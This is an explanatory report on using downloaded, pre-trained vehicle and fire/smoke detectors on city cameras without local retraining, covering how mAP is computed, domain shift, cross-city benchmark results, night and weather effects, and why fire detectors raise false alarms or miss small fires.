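# Using Pre-Trained Traffic and Fire Detectors in a City Without Retraining: What Goes Wrong and How to Validate Them

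## What is a pre-trained detector, and how does its output become an emergency call?

An object detector is a program that takes an image and draws labelled boxes around the things in it, such as cars and people. Nearly all current detectors are neural networks, which learn from large collections of images on which people have drawn the boxes by hand. A pre-trained detector is one that someone else has already trained. A city or its contractor (the "deployer", in the language of AI regulation) can download such a model, connect it to its existing cameras at junctions and in tunnels, and use it to raise alarms for stopped vehicles, crashes, smoke or flames. To judge whether those alarms justify sending a fire engine, one needs to know what the detector outputs, what its published accuracy score measures, and what happens between detection and dispatch.

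### Boxes, confidence and mAP

A detector returns a list of detections for each image. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (Deshmukh, Hambarde and Proença, 2026), a survey of how detectors behave away from their training data, represents each entry as a box, a class label and a confidence score. In the sample output for Intel's *Vehicle Detection*, a free model package for traffic cameras, one entry reads "bus 0.92", followed by the pixel coordinates of two opposite corners of the box.

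It is safer to use the 0.92 to rank boxes than to read it as a 92% chance that there is a bus. Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025) warn in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* that confidence scores often overstate or understate the real uncertainty and carry no statistical guarantee. The deployer picks a threshold, say 0.4, and the system ignores every box that scores lower.

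Researchers grade a detector by running it on images with hand-drawn boxes and measuring how well its boxes overlap them. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. If the hand-drawn box is 100 pixels square and the detector's box is the same size but 20 pixels too far right, the two share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so the IoU is 0.67. This counts as a hit under the customary cut-off of 0.5, provided the class is right. If the box is 40 pixels off, the IoU drops to 0.43, and the box counts as a false positive and the object as missed, even though a person looking at the screen would say the detector had found it.

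From hits and errors come two ratios. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are hits, and recall is the share of real objects that it found. Take a tiny test set with three labelled fires, on which a detector returns four "fire" boxes, and go down the list from the most confident:

| Confidence | Hit? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | yes | 1/1 | 1/3 |
| 0.8 | no | 1/2 | 1/3 |
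| 0.6 | yes | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 0.5 | no | 2/4 | 2/3 |

Average precision summarizes this table in one number. The eleven-point version that Zouzou and colleagues describe takes the best precision the detector reaches at or above each recall level (0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1) and averages the eleven values. Here the levels from 0 to 0.3 get a precision of 1, those from 0.4 to 0.6 get 2/3, and the remaining four get 0 because the detector never found the third fire. The average is 6/11, or about 0.55. If the same detector scores 0.75 for smoke, its mean average precision (mAP) over the two classes is about 0.65. mAP@50 uses an overlap cut-off of 0.5, while mAP@50:95 averages over ten cut-offs from 0.5 to 0.95, so loosely drawn boxes lower the score more.

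mAP is a sensible way to compare detectors, but it describes an alarm poorly because it summarises all thresholds, while the deployer has to use one. In the example, a threshold of 0.7 finds one fire, misses two and raises one false alarm. Lowering it to 0.55 finds a second fire without adding a false alarm, yet the mAP is the same. mAP also doesn't take time into account. Many test images are chosen because they contain something to detect, whereas a street camera mostly films nothing of interest. Ultralytics, the company behind the popular YOLO family of detectors, cautions in *COCO Dataset* that a model trained and validated only on images containing the object will give more false positives on scenes without it.

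### What "without fine-tuning" leaves out

The standard YOLO models are trained on COCO, which Lin, Maire and colleagues describe in *Microsoft COCO* (2014) as a collection of 328,000 photographs, largely taken by amateurs and posted on Flickr. The released set has 80 classes, including person, bicycle, car, motorcycle, bus and truck, but none for fire, smoke or a crash. Lin and colleagues deliberately labeled only countable "things" and left out "stuff" without clear boundaries, such as sky or grass. Smoke would presumably have been left out as "stuff", and a crash is an event rather than an object.

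So a fire detector built on one of these models has already had a second round of training, called fine-tuning. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on new labelled images, which changes its weights, the millions of numbers that determine its output. For example, the developer e1250 fine-tuned YOLO26 on a public dataset of home fires for *Safety Detection*. A city that downloads this detector and uses it at a bus depot has done no fine-tuning itself, but it is using a model that was fine-tuned on images of home fires.

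"Without fine-tuning" means only that nobody has trained the model on images from the deployer's own cameras. The detector's weights stay frozen as downloaded, though the deployer may still change settings such as the threshold or the input resolution.

*Video Detector* (Şen, Gümüşkaya and Pazar, 2026) describes the retraining that a city skips when it uses a pre-trained detector unchanged. For a traffic system in Istanbul, developers collect images at each new junction under various conditions, label them, add them to a common training set and fine-tune one model for all junctions. The set holds 82,700 images with 275,530 labels, and the various models took between 36 and 80 hours each to train. But the version that runs live at the traffic lights still uses an old detector, because regulatory and operational constraints on updating the signal controllers kept the team from replacing it.

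A frozen vehicle detector draws boxes around cars but not collisions, so a second program usually has to infer a crash from how the boxes move. Saha, Mannan and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Traffic Accident Detection via a Coarse-to-Fine VLM-Tracking Pipeline*, did this using only frozen components on 2,027 clips from real street cameras. First, a vision-language model, which accepts both images and text, skims the clip to find the rough moment of impact. A YOLO detector then boxes the vehicles in the four seconds around that moment, and a tracker gives each vehicle a number that stays the same from frame to frame. Finally, the vision-language model reviews the numbered frames to identify the time, place and type of collision. The system scored 0.504 on a 0-to-1 scale that combines all three answers, compared with 0.412 for the organisers' best baseline.

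*SynCrash* (2026) uses simple geometry to find the point of impact. If the boxes around two vehicles overlap, it places the impact at the centre of the overlap. If no boxes overlap, it extends the paths of approaching vehicles to where they would meet. If no vehicles are detected, it uses the middle of the frame.

These are good results for models that never trained on the cameras in question. But Saha and colleagues' task assumes that each clip contains an accident, and the geometry in *SynCrash* starts from an already estimated accident time. On a live camera, the boxes of two cars overlap whenever one passes behind the other, which happens all day. A score for "when, where and what type" does not measure the harder part of raising an alarm, which is deciding whether there was a crash at all.

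### From the camera to the siren

A detector's input depends on the camera and the video encoder. The camera's height and lens, along with the lighting, limit how large and clear a vehicle or flame can appear. The encoder then discards detail to save bandwidth. Saha and colleagues found that night scenes and heavy compression lowered the detector's confidence across the whole picture, so that it often missed vehicles altogether. Many detectors also shrink the frame before they process it. At a common default input width of 640 pixels, a flame 15 pixels across in a 1,920-pixel-wide frame shrinks to 5 pixels. Pyronear's *yolo11s_sensitive-detector*, a public model for spotting the first smoke of a wildfire, uses a larger input size of 1,024 pixels and a threshold of only 0.2.

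After applying the threshold, the system checks, or should check, whether a detection persists over time. For example, it might raise an alarm only when five successive frames show smoke in roughly the same place. This removes boxes that appear for only a single frame, but it delays the alarm. Detecting stopped vehicles requires such a check because a single frame cannot show that a car has stopped; a tracker has to establish that the same car has stayed in the same place.

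Cities handle the alarm differently. It may go to an operator, who looks at the image and decides whether to call the dispatcher, or it may trigger an action automatically. In Istanbul, an engineer draws a "virtual loop" on the camera image. When a tracked vehicle crosses the loop, the system signals the traffic-light controller, which adjusts the phases without human review. A false detection there takes a few seconds of green light from other drivers. The same setup could also trigger a lane-closure sign or a call to the fire service, where a false detection would do much more harm.

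The steps after the detector can discard an alarm but cannot create one. If no box clears the threshold, the rule has nothing to count, the operator gets no prompt to look, and the city learns of the fire when someone phones to report it. Deshmukh and colleagues similarly note that, within a detector, improving the later stages cannot recover an object for which the early stages proposed no candidate box. Adding checks after the detector can therefore reduce false alarms but not missed events, and a deployer who adds them has to make sure they do not also discard real events.

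### Three kinds of domain shift

A model's source domain is the images it was trained on, and its target domain is the images it processes in use. Any difference between the two is called domain shift. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) distinguishes three forms of domain shift, based on which part of the relation between an image *x* and its correct label *y* has changed.

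In covariate shift, the distribution of images, *p(x)*, changes, but the correct answer for any given image, *p(y | x)*, stays the same. For example, a detector trained on clear daytime photographs may be used at a foggy junction, where the correct label for a car is still "car" but the cars look different from those in training.

Events can become more or less frequent while still looking the same. This is called prior probability shift, where *p(y)* changes but *p(x | y)* does not. For example, half the images in a crash dataset may show a crash, while a given junction may go for months without one. At that junction, the detector can be as accurate as its developer claimed, both on images with crashes and on images without them, and still produce mostly false alarms because real crashes are so rare.

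The meaning of a label can also change (concept shift: *p(y | x)* changes, *p(x)* does not). Whoever labelled the training images would correctly call a charcoal grill at a street-food stall "fire", but a dispatcher would not treat it as an emergency. *Enhanced Real Time Fire Detection Systems*, by Youssef, Marie and Naiem, treats separating dangerous fires from harmless ones as its own task, and adds further algorithms to its fire detector to do it. Vehicle labels also vary from place to place. *BMD-45* (2026), a dataset of Indian street-camera images, labels hatchbacks, sedans, SUVs and multi-utility vehicles separately, and must merge them into "car" before comparing results with datasets that use only the broader label.

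The form matters because training on foggy images may help with fog, but a perfect flame detector would still report the grill. In practice the forms occur together. Deshmukh and colleagues divide the causes more finely, into five, and stress that they are not independent. A camera on a higher pole makes every vehicle look smaller and also brings a new stretch of roadside into view, perhaps with a food stall on it.

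### Why reuse is attractive

A city may still have good reasons not to train on local images. Labelling takes a lot of work, as the hours spent on COCO and the quarter of a million boxes from Istanbul suggest. Examples of fires and crashes are also slow to collect, since a city probably has few recordings of fires in its own tunnels. Fine-tuning also means storing footage of people in the street and showing it to annotators, which raises privacy questions. A frozen detector largely avoids these, although testing it still takes some local footage. And reuse often works. Glenn Jocher of Ultralytics told a user that a COCO-trained model can do well in a real application if the objects resemble COCO's 80 classes, and recommended fine-tuning for specialised domains and unfamiliar objects. Ordinary cars are an especially favourable case because COCO has a class for them.

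The chip maker Intel makes pre-trained detectors very easy to reuse through its *Metro Analytics Catalog*, which offers "ready-to-deploy" models with sample code. One of them, *Fire and Smoke Detection*, is meant for rail depots, tunnels, trackside vegetation and "Automated Incident Escalation". A script downloads the weights of a community-made detector, converts them for Intel hardware and fetches a wildfire video for testing. The sample program turns a banner red if a single box labelled fire or smoke has a confidence of 0.4 or more, and it judges each frame separately. Intel describes triggering alerts once a detection is "confirmed", but the sample has no confirmation step. This is only sample code, and a competent contractor would add a rule that takes several frames into account.

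The missing accuracy figures are harder to excuse, because figures exist for what is probably the same detector. *YOLOv26 Fire Detection* (AL-Haismawi, 2026) describes a model with the same name, size and classes as Intel's base model. AL-Haismawi trained it on 8,939 images and reports an mAP@50 of 94.9%, with 89.6% precision and 88.8% recall. AL-Haismawi also warns that accuracy may fall in low light, that fog and steam can affect smoke detection, and that the model performs best on images similar to its training data. A tunnel is dim, its air can be hazy with exhaust, and it probably looks little like most pictures in a general fire dataset. Intel's model card omits all of these warnings, which someone choosing a detector for a tunnel would need.

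In *City Sentinel*, Shabir, Fatima and colleagues (2026) come closer to a complete city system. The team, at the GIK Institute in Pakistan, connected six detection modules, including fire and smoke and road accidents, to live camera streams and one operator dashboard. They argue for open-source parts on the grounds that public bodies with little money cannot license a commercial platform. Their hardware figures support this argument, since one consumer graphics card handles four streams within a two-second limit, with a median delay of 743 milliseconds.

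On test data kept out of training, the fire and smoke module reaches an mAP@0.5 of 0.873. The accident module has a precision of 0.791 and a recall of 0.768, so about one in five of its alarms was false and it missed nearly a quarter of the crashes. Shabir and colleagues break down their face-recognition results by lighting, with the match rate falling from 91.2% to roughly 75% in dim light, but they don't do this for fire or accidents. The system judges each frame separately, with no tracking over time. It shows alerts only on the dashboard, so a false one does little harm for now, but Shabir and colleagues list notification by text message, email or phone as future work. Before connecting those channels, a city needs to know the number of false alarms per camera-day, meaning the separate false alarms that one camera produces in 24 hours. Shabir and colleagues ran their system on live streams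 and could have counted these, but they don't report the number, and it can't be calculated from the mAP.

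## How much accuracy do traffic detectors lose on new cameras, in new cities and in bad weather?

The loss in accuracy depends on how the street differs from the training images and on which objects the alarm has to detect. A detector moved to a new city can lose almost nothing on ordinary cars in daylight, but more than half its score on buses and trucks seen by the same cameras. In a 2026 competition on an unfamiliar city, even the winner scored below 0.1 on small, distant objects.

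Most of the scores here are mAP@50:95 on a scale from 0 to 1. A score of 0.6 does not mean that a detector finds 60% of the vehicles. Scores are comparable only when the detectors were tested on the same images.

### An off-the-shelf detector in Bengaluru

An experiment in Bengaluru comes closest to what happens when a city downloads a standard model. Sharma, Mhatre and colleagues (2025), in *The Urban Vision Hackathon Dataset and Models*, took detectors trained only on COCO and tested them on 400 images from the city's street cameras, with labels drawn by paid experts. They then trained the same designs on local images and repeated the test. The best design, RT-DETR-X, had these average precisions:

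| Training | Overlap cut-off | Car | Bus | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO only | 0.5 to 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| COCO, then Bengaluru | 0.5 to 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| COCO only | 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| COCO, then Bengaluru | 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.89 |

Another design, DAMO-YOLO-L, scored 0.65 on cars both before and after local training. A city that only wants to detect cars in daylight could therefore reasonably use the free model without retraining it.

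For buses, loosely drawn boxes can't explain the loss, because the gap is even wider at the lenient cut-off of 0.5. The detector must either miss many buses or label them as something else. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to the high viewpoint, which changes the appearance of large vehicles most. *Urban Traffic Surveillance (UTS)* (2021), which describes an older tracking system built on a general-purpose detector, reports similar errors that were rare but regular, especially on trucks and buses.

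Differences in labels may also explain some of the loss. The Bengaluru scheme separates light commercial vehicles from trucks, while COCO only has "truck". If a COCO-trained detector labels a small goods carrier a truck, the label is correct under COCO's scheme but may count as a false positive in the test. That mistake doesn't matter for an alarm that fires on any stopped vehicle, so the score probably overstates the loss for that use.

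Vehicles with no COCO class are a bigger worry. A detector may label an auto-rickshaw "car" or "motorcycle", or miss it entirely. A broken-down rickshaw can still raise a stopped-vehicle alarm if it is mislabelled, but not if it is missed. Detectors such as Grounding DINO take the names of the wanted objects as text and need no retraining for a new class, but *BMD-45* reports a score of just 0.13 for Grounding DINO on expert-labelled street-camera images from Bengaluru.

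### Camera height, distance and lens

A dashcam looks along the road from one or two metres up, while a street camera typically looks down at an angle from four to eight metres. The higher view shows more of a vehicle's roof, changes the proportions of the box around it, and changes how vehicles in a queue hide one another. A detector trained on dashcam images may miss partly hidden vehicles or draw one box around two of them.

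*BMD-45* trained the same detector design twice, once on dashcam images of Indian roads and once on images from Bengaluru's street cameras. When tested on the street cameras, the dashcam version scored 0.468 and the street-camera version 0.823. Both versions learned from Indian traffic, which suggests that the camera's viewpoint caused the gap, although the street-camera training set was also more than three times as large.

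Detectors trained on fixed cameras can also lose accuracy in a new city. A detector trained on UA-DETRAC, a collection from Chinese highway cameras, scored 0.336 on Bengaluru's cars, buses and vans, while the same design trained on Bengaluru images scored 0.838. The loss was much smaller in the other direction. On the Chinese highways, the Bengaluru-trained detector scored 0.578 and the highway-trained one 0.674. UA-DETRAC has 1.21 million bounding boxes, but they show only about 8,250 different vehicles at 24 locations, whereas Bengaluru's images came from 3,679 cameras. The number of different cameras in the training set seems to matter more than the number of boxes, and a buyer can ask a supplier how many cameras were used.

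However, the gaps in *BMD-45* are probably somewhat too large, because the volunteers who labelled its images started from boxes drawn by a detector already tuned on Bengaluru. In the first batch of this work, Sharma and colleagues found that volunteers left about 83% of the annotations unchanged. The local detector that scored 0.838 has the same design as the one that drew those boxes and learned from them, so part of its score comes from drawing boxes the way the earlier detector did. With expert labels, the best local detector in the earlier experiment reached 0.67. The low scores of detectors trained elsewhere seem more reliable, since the best dashcam-trained detector also scored low on expert labels, at 0.46.

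Distant objects are harder to detect because they look smaller. In a 1,920-pixel-wide picture from a camera with a 60-degree field of view, a car 1.8 metres wide covers about 100 pixels at 30 metres and 20 pixels at 150 metres. If the detector first shrinks the picture to a width of 640 pixels, the distant car is 7 pixels wide, with hardly any visible windows or wheels. It is also harder to box accurately. Shifting its box sideways by 2 pixels cuts the overlap score to 0.56, compared with 0.89 for the same shift on the nearby car.

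Some cities' cameras have far lower resolution. In *Scaling Traffic Insights with AI and Language Model-Powered Camera Systems*, Zuo, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used 936 public cameras in New York whose images are only 240 pixels high. The nearby car from the example would be about 22 pixels wide in these images, before any further shrinking. A detector trained on drone footage improved on every class after further training on 5,456 labelled local images, most notably on bicycles and trucks.

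Some of the New York cameras also move. More than half kept a fixed view, but operators sometimes turned the others to look at other things, including emergencies. Zuo and colleagues wanted long-term traffic trends, so they could keep only the images from each camera's most common view. An alarm system can't ignore the other images. If it watches a lane marked on the picture and an operator turns the camera, the marked area may then cover a pavement or a row of parked cars.

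A fisheye lens lets one camera cover a whole junction, but it bends and squeezes everything near the edge of the picture, where motion blur also tends to be strongest. *A Unified Detection Pipeline for Robust Object Detection in Fisheye-Based Traffic Surveillance* (Owor, Asamoah and colleagues, 2025) trained several detectors on images from 35 fisheye cameras in Hsinchu, Taiwan. One of the better small models found 60% of the cars in the validation images but only 28% of the pedestrians. These models had trained on fisheye images, so an off-the-shelf detector would presumably do worse.

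The most accurate single model had a recall of 0.937 and a precision of 0.987 for cars on the validation images. An ensemble built around it had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.637 on the competition's test. The test covered all classes, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but a city that had seen only the validation scores would have expected a much higher test score.

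### A competition on an unseen city

Track 6 of the 2026 AI City Challenge, an annual contest in traffic video analysis, tested how detectors trained in one city perform when images from another are added. Teams trained detectors on images from one city, and the organisers tested them on a hidden set that mixed images from that city with images from another, which no detector had trained on. *DRAFE* (Agbobli, Agorku and colleagues, 2026) reports 10,374 images for training, 2,564 for validation and 14,868 in the hidden test. The ten classes were car, van, pickup truck, single truck, combination truck, heavy-duty vehicle, trailer, motorcycle, bicycle and person.

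Participants could download only a small sample of the data. They sent their training code to a closed platform and received only overall scores. This protected the privacy of people in the footage, but it also prevented teams from examining their models' mistakes.

The winning entry, described in *Rethinking Pre-Training and Augmentation for Zero-Shot Cross-City Object Detection* (Pham, Ho and colleagues, 2026), raised mAP from a baseline of 23.24 (0.232 on the scale used here) to 47.53. The baseline was a small detector pre-trained on COCO and then trained on the source city for eight passes through the data. The same detector scored 26.72 after a single pass, so the extra training lowered its score on the mixed test, probably because it was fitting the source city's peculiarities.

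Most of the winners' improvement came from a larger model, pre-training on a varied collection of other traffic images, and higher resolution. They also compared more than twenty configurations on the hidden test and reported the best, which slightly inflates their final score. The second-place team scored 42.81, and the tenth of the 25 teams scored 35.29.

Kim (2026), in *Frozen High-Resolution Inference for Cross-City Object Detection*, provides the most useful warning for a buyer. Kim's first detector scored 0.767 on validation images from the source city and 0.327 on the hidden test. Its score on small objects was about 0.05. The server's breakdown by size shows the same weakness further up the table:

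| Entry | All objects | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner | 0.475 | 0.092 | 0.304 | 0.611 |
| Sixth place | 0.402 | 0.057 | 0.234 | 0.546 |
| Kim's first detector | 0.327 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.469 |

The server didn't score the two cities separately, so the drop from 0.767 to 0.327 doesn't show how much accuracy the detector lost by changing cities. Kim explicitly declines to attribute any result to the unseen city. A rough calculation suggests that something else may also have lowered the score. Suppose the detector scored 0.767 on the source-city images in the hidden test and zero on all the others. If mAP were a simple average over images, an overall score of 0.327 would mean that only 43% of the test images came from the source city. If the detector had any success in the new city, the source city's share would have to be even smaller. mAP isn't a simple average, and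 the organisers haven't published the shares, but the hidden source-city images may well have been harder than the validation images, perhaps because they came from other cameras. If so, a supplier's validation score could overstate a detector's accuracy even within one city.

Every entry was trained on street-camera traffic with the right ten classes, unlike a model trained only on COCO, so these results also don't show how a purely off-the-shelf detector would perform. But the competition required fine distinctions, such as between a single truck and a combination truck, that aren't needed for most alarms.

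The scores also depend on low-confidence boxes that an alarm system would discard. The winners kept every box with a confidence of at least 0.02, because a detector in an unfamiliar city often gives correct boxes low confidence. Agbobli and colleagues submitted 300 boxes per image, although the labelled images averaged only about 12 objects. When they cut the output to about 23 boxes per image, their score on a development set fell from roughly 0.41 to 0.35. Extra wrong boxes barely lower mAP as long as they rank below the correct ones. A city that used a confidence threshold of 0.4 would remove many of these wrong boxes, but it would also lose the correct boxes that fall below the threshold.

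### Night, weather and colour

Neither Track 6 nor the Bengaluru experiments show how much accuracy a detector will lose at night or in fog. The Track 6 server did not break scores down by weather or time of day. The Bengaluru teams left out nighttime footage because many of the cameras switch to black and white after dark.

At night, headlights can saturate the camera sensor while the rest of the vehicle stays dark. The detector may miss the vehicle or draw a box around the glare, and reflections on a wet road can produce a second box. Long exposures also blur moving objects. Unlit, broken-down cars are the least visible, though they are among the vehicles a city would most want to find.

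Night footage is also scarce in training sets. *TrafficMOT* (2023), a dataset for tracking vehicles, has 1,761 videos from clear days, 218 from fog and 123 from night. Owor and colleagues had so few night scenes from Hsinchu that they added artificial ones. Xu (2025), in *Data Shift of Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, turned daytime dashcam pictures into night-like ones for training and reports better detection than with the baseline models. That suggests the lack of night examples is part of the problem, though dashcams, unlike street cameras, have the car's headlights to light the scene.

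*Rain Removal in Traffic Surveillance* (2018) divides bad weather into two groups. Fog, mist and haze are steady and lower the contrast of the whole scene. Rain and snow produce moving streaks, which can briefly hide objects. The streaks should therefore make detection boxes flicker from frame to frame, while fog can make the detector miss a vehicle for as long as the fog lasts.

Fog obscures distant vehicles more than near ones. By the standard formula, the fraction of contrast an object keeps at distance *d* is e^(−3*d*/*V*), where *V* is the visibility. With a visibility of 200 metres, a car 30 metres away keeps 64% of its contrast and a car 150 metres away keeps about 11%. The distant car was already only 7 pixels wide, so the vehicles that lose the most contrast are also the smallest in the image. A single average score for fog would combine cars that the detector finds easily with cars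 that are nearly invisible.

Better data is becoming available, such as TSBOW, a 2026 benchmark of 48,000 manually labelled street-camera images in sun, rain and snow. Pham and colleagues describe it and list it among the datasets they used for pre-training. With their largest model and other settings equal, moving from COCO weights to pre-training on 40,000 varied traffic images raised the Track 6 score from 39.30 to 42.04. It is impossible to say how much of that gain came from the bad-weather images, because the collection also added new cameras, places and vehicles.

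White balance is the camera's correction for the colour of the light. The same white van can look bluish on one camera under cloud and yellow on another under sodium lamps, and a detector that relies on colour may then lose confidence or choose the wrong class. To prevent this, Pham and colleagues removed colour in both training and use, and strengthened contrast and edges. At the same resolutions, this raised their score from 45.71 to 46.63, but their winning version kept colour. Kim corrected the colour balance only when running the detector, and the score fell from 0.3654 to 0.3647. White balance appears to be a minor cause of accuracy loss compared with object size.

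Compression may matter more, although these experiments don't isolate it. A small grey car on a grey road is mostly fine detail, which the encoder discards. The car can blur into the road or break into blocks whose edges look like those of objects. That would fit the low confidence that Saha and colleagues saw on heavily compressed crash clips.

### How a bad box becomes a bad alarm

A typical stopped-vehicle rule raises an alarm when a bounding box keeps the same tracking ID and stays in nearly the same place for, say, ten seconds. The rule can fail even if most of the boxes are right.

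Suppose the system checks five frames a second, or 50 frames in ten seconds, and the tracker drops a vehicle after six frames in a row without a box. If the detector finds a stopped car in 90% of frames and its misses are independent, the tracker will lose the car in that time in about one in 25,000 cases. If the detector finds it in only 50% of frames, the tracker will lose it in about 31% of cases. Each time, the tracker gives the car a new number and the ten seconds start again.

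In practice, misses are correlated across frames. A stationary car in deep shadow looks much the same in every frame, so a detector that misses it once will probably keep missing it. A recall of 50% may then mean that the system always finds the same half of the stopped cars and misses the rest no matter how long they stay there.

When a bus drives in front of a stopped car, the tracker may lose the car or assign its ID number to the bus. *Urban Traffic Surveillance (UTS)* treats short, partial blockages as manageable but describes long ones as a continuing problem for any system with a single viewpoint. A tracker that only links boxes of the same class will also start a new ID number if the detector labels a vehicle "van" in one frame and "truck" in the next.

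"Nearly the same place" is hard to define because the same movement covers fewer pixels farther from the camera. With the camera from the earlier example mounted six metres up, a car that drives from 150 to 140 metres away moves only about 5 pixels down the picture, while one that drives from 30 to 20 metres away moves more than 150. A rule that allows 5 pixels of movement everywhere will count slow, distant traffic as stopped. If the limit is lower, a box that wobbles by a few pixels will make a stationary car appear to be moving, and the alarm won't go off.

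Some false alarms occur even when the detector makes no error, because parked cars and cars at a red light really have stopped. The designer has to mark parking bays on the picture and make the system ignore queues, for instance by suppressing the alarm when many vehicles stand still together. This suppression rule also depends on good detection, because vehicles in a dense queue hide one another. If the detector finds only one of eight, the system will register a lone stopped vehicle and raise the alarm.

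Crash alarms are more fragile, since a collision involves at least two vehicles and lasts only a moment. If a car hits a motorcycle and the detector misses the motorcycle, there is only one box, so there is no collision between boxes to detect. If the detector briefly merges two cars, the box can jump, and the tracker then records a sudden change of speed that many rules would treat as a sign of impact. Crashed vehicles may also end up on their side or in pieces, and ordinary traffic datasets contain few examples of these.

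Collections of real crashes are small and probably unrepresentative. *Vision Technologies with Applications in Traffic Surveillance Systems* (2024), a survey, lists one with 1,416 traffic-camera videos from YouTube and notes small objects among its difficulties. People presumably upload crashes that are easy to see, but a deployed detector also has to catch crashes far from the camera.

### What the average hides

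mAP gives every class the same weight, however common or important it is. With ten classes, a detector can fail completely on one of them and lose at most a tenth of a point. The winning 0.475 in Track 6, for example, is compatible with a score of zero on motorcycles and an average of 0.528 on the other nine classes. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the server published no scores by class, so the leaderboard can't rule it out.

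Counting all objects together hides poor accuracy on rare classes even more. Agbobli and colleagues assembled their own training set of 203,619 labelled objects, of which 84.5% were cars and people and only 390 were trailers. Missing every trailer would lower a detector's overall detection rate by 0.2 percentage points.

Merging classes has a similar effect. After local training, RT-DETR-X scored 0.62 on Bengaluru's buses when Sharma and colleagues counted buses and mini-buses as one class. When they counted the two separately, it scored 0.52 on buses and 0.14 on mini-buses. Local training had not fixed the low accuracy on mini-buses, which are rare and look much like buses.

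The survey by Deshmukh and colleagues adds that mAP can't be cleanly separated into a score for each stage of detection, so better classification can hide worse box placement, or the reverse. They recommend measuring the stages separately: whether the detector proposes a box at all, whether it picks the right class, how well the box fits, and whether the confidence can be trusted. For a stopped-vehicle alarm, proposing a box matters far more than picking the right class.

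Even a full table of scores by class would not show how well a detector works in emergencies, because the classes don't separate emergencies from ordinary scenes. A motorcyclist lying in the road at night counts as one "person" among thousands, most of them upright and on the pavement. A detector could find 95% of people and still miss nearly everyone who has fallen.

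## Why do fire and smoke detectors raise false alarms or miss fires at new sites?

Fire detectors perform less predictably at new sites than vehicle detectors do. Fog, lamps and sunsets can trigger false alarms because they share colours and textures with fire and smoke, and detectors can miss an early fire because it may cover only a few pixels. Public fire datasets also contain few images from street cameras, so a detector can score well on them without having learned to distinguish fire from local look-alikes or to recognise a small fire from a street camera's viewpoint.

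### Why fire is harder to recognise than a vehicle

Flames and smoke lack the stable arrangement of parts that a car has in its wheels, windows and roof. A flame changes shape several times a second, and its colour depends on the fuel and the camera's exposure. Smoke has no firm outline and lets the background show through. If a thin plume with a brightness of 180, on a scale from 0 to 255, hides a tenth of the light from a hillside with a brightness of 100, the camera records 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 180 = 108. Video compression can easily remove that difference of 8.

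Real plumes can be fainter than that. *SmokeBench* (Qi, Li and Barnes, 2025) tested AI models on images from fixed wildfire cameras in Southern California. In the faintest fifth of the smoke images, the average brightness inside the box around the smoke differed from the background by less than 2.5%.

Smoke's edges are also hard to place, so two careful people will draw different boxes around it. Grounding DINO, the text-prompted detector that did badly on Bengaluru's vehicles, had an average overlap (IoU) of 0.245 with the hand-drawn smoke boxes, while Qi and colleagues report 0.773 for a small YOLO model trained on smoke.

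Detectors can also fail because their training images differ from the footage at a new site. *Fire and Smoke Datasets in 20 Years* (Haeri Boroujeni, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) lists at least eleven datasets collected through search engines and five filmed from drones. VisiFire, which was made for surveillance cameras, has 12 videos of at most 400 by 256 pixels. Search engines favour dramatic pictures. *Scrapping The Web For Early Wildfire Detection* (Lostanlen, Isla and colleagues, 2024) reports that Google searches for early smoke plumes returned mainly close-ups of big flames.

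Even among wildfire smoke datasets, the size of the smoke in the picture varies widely. In the ones that Lostanlen and colleagues compare, the average smoke box covers between 0.175% and 14.4% of the picture. In a frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, those areas equal squares about 60 and 550 pixels wide. The large boxes come partly from cameras that had already zoomed in on the fire. Such images give a detector few training examples of fires that nobody has noticed yet.

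### What looks like fire or smoke

The fire-free images that receive the highest confidence scores show what a detector mistakes for fire or smoke. In *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, Sandireddy (2026) examined these images for two public detectors trained on D-Fire, a dataset of 21,527 images. The high-scoring images included a forest in fog, clouds over mountains, a warm wall lamp in a bedroom, street lights at night and decorative lights.

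*SAFIRE* (Li, Suryanto and colleagues, 2026) shows a light bulb falsely detected as fire and water vapour at a firefighting scene mistaken for smoke. *Cross-Domain Fire Detection Across Indoor and Outdoor Scenes* (2026) lists sunset glow, sunlight reflections, neon lights and screens as other sources of false alarms. *Fire Vigilance Pocket* (Wang, Zhang and Huang, 2025) warns that software may also mistake a real flame's reflection for more flame.

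| Where or when | Look-alike | Cue it shares with fire or smoke |
|---|---|---|
| Coasts, valleys, cool mornings | Fog, low cloud | Pale, soft-edged area that hides the background |
| Dry streets, building sites | Dust | Translucent cloud that spreads from one point |
| Cold weather, kitchens, power stations | Steam | White plume that rises from a source |
| Snowy streets in sunshine | Glare | Bright patch without detail, like an overexposed flame |
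| Cameras facing east or west | Sunrise, sunset | Orange and red around a bright centre |
| Night streets, tunnels | Lamps, neon signs | Warm glow against a dark background |
| Any road | Red or orange vehicles | Large area of flame colour |
| After rain | Reflections of lights on the road | Long, wavering orange streaks |

The entries for dust and snow glare follow from the shared cues, and a deployer would have to test locally how much trouble they cause. That depends on the fire-free pictures in the training set, because a detector only learns to separate fire from what those pictures show. If they were all taken on clear days, the detector can learn to treat anything pale and blurry as smoke, and it would then mistake fog for smoke.

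### Fires that get no box

Haze and sunsets can hide real fires as well as imitate them. The worst misses by one of Sandireddy's detectors included a tiny fire on the horizon at sunset and a faint plume in haze. The detector drew no box on these fires even when Sandireddy kept every detection with a confidence of 0.001 or more, so no usable threshold would have caught them.

Distance explains many such cases. The camera in the earlier example has a 60-degree field of view and produces a picture 1,920 pixels wide. A plume 2 metres across and 500 metres away is about 7 pixels wide in that picture, and about 2 pixels wide if the detector shrinks the picture to a width of 640 pixels.

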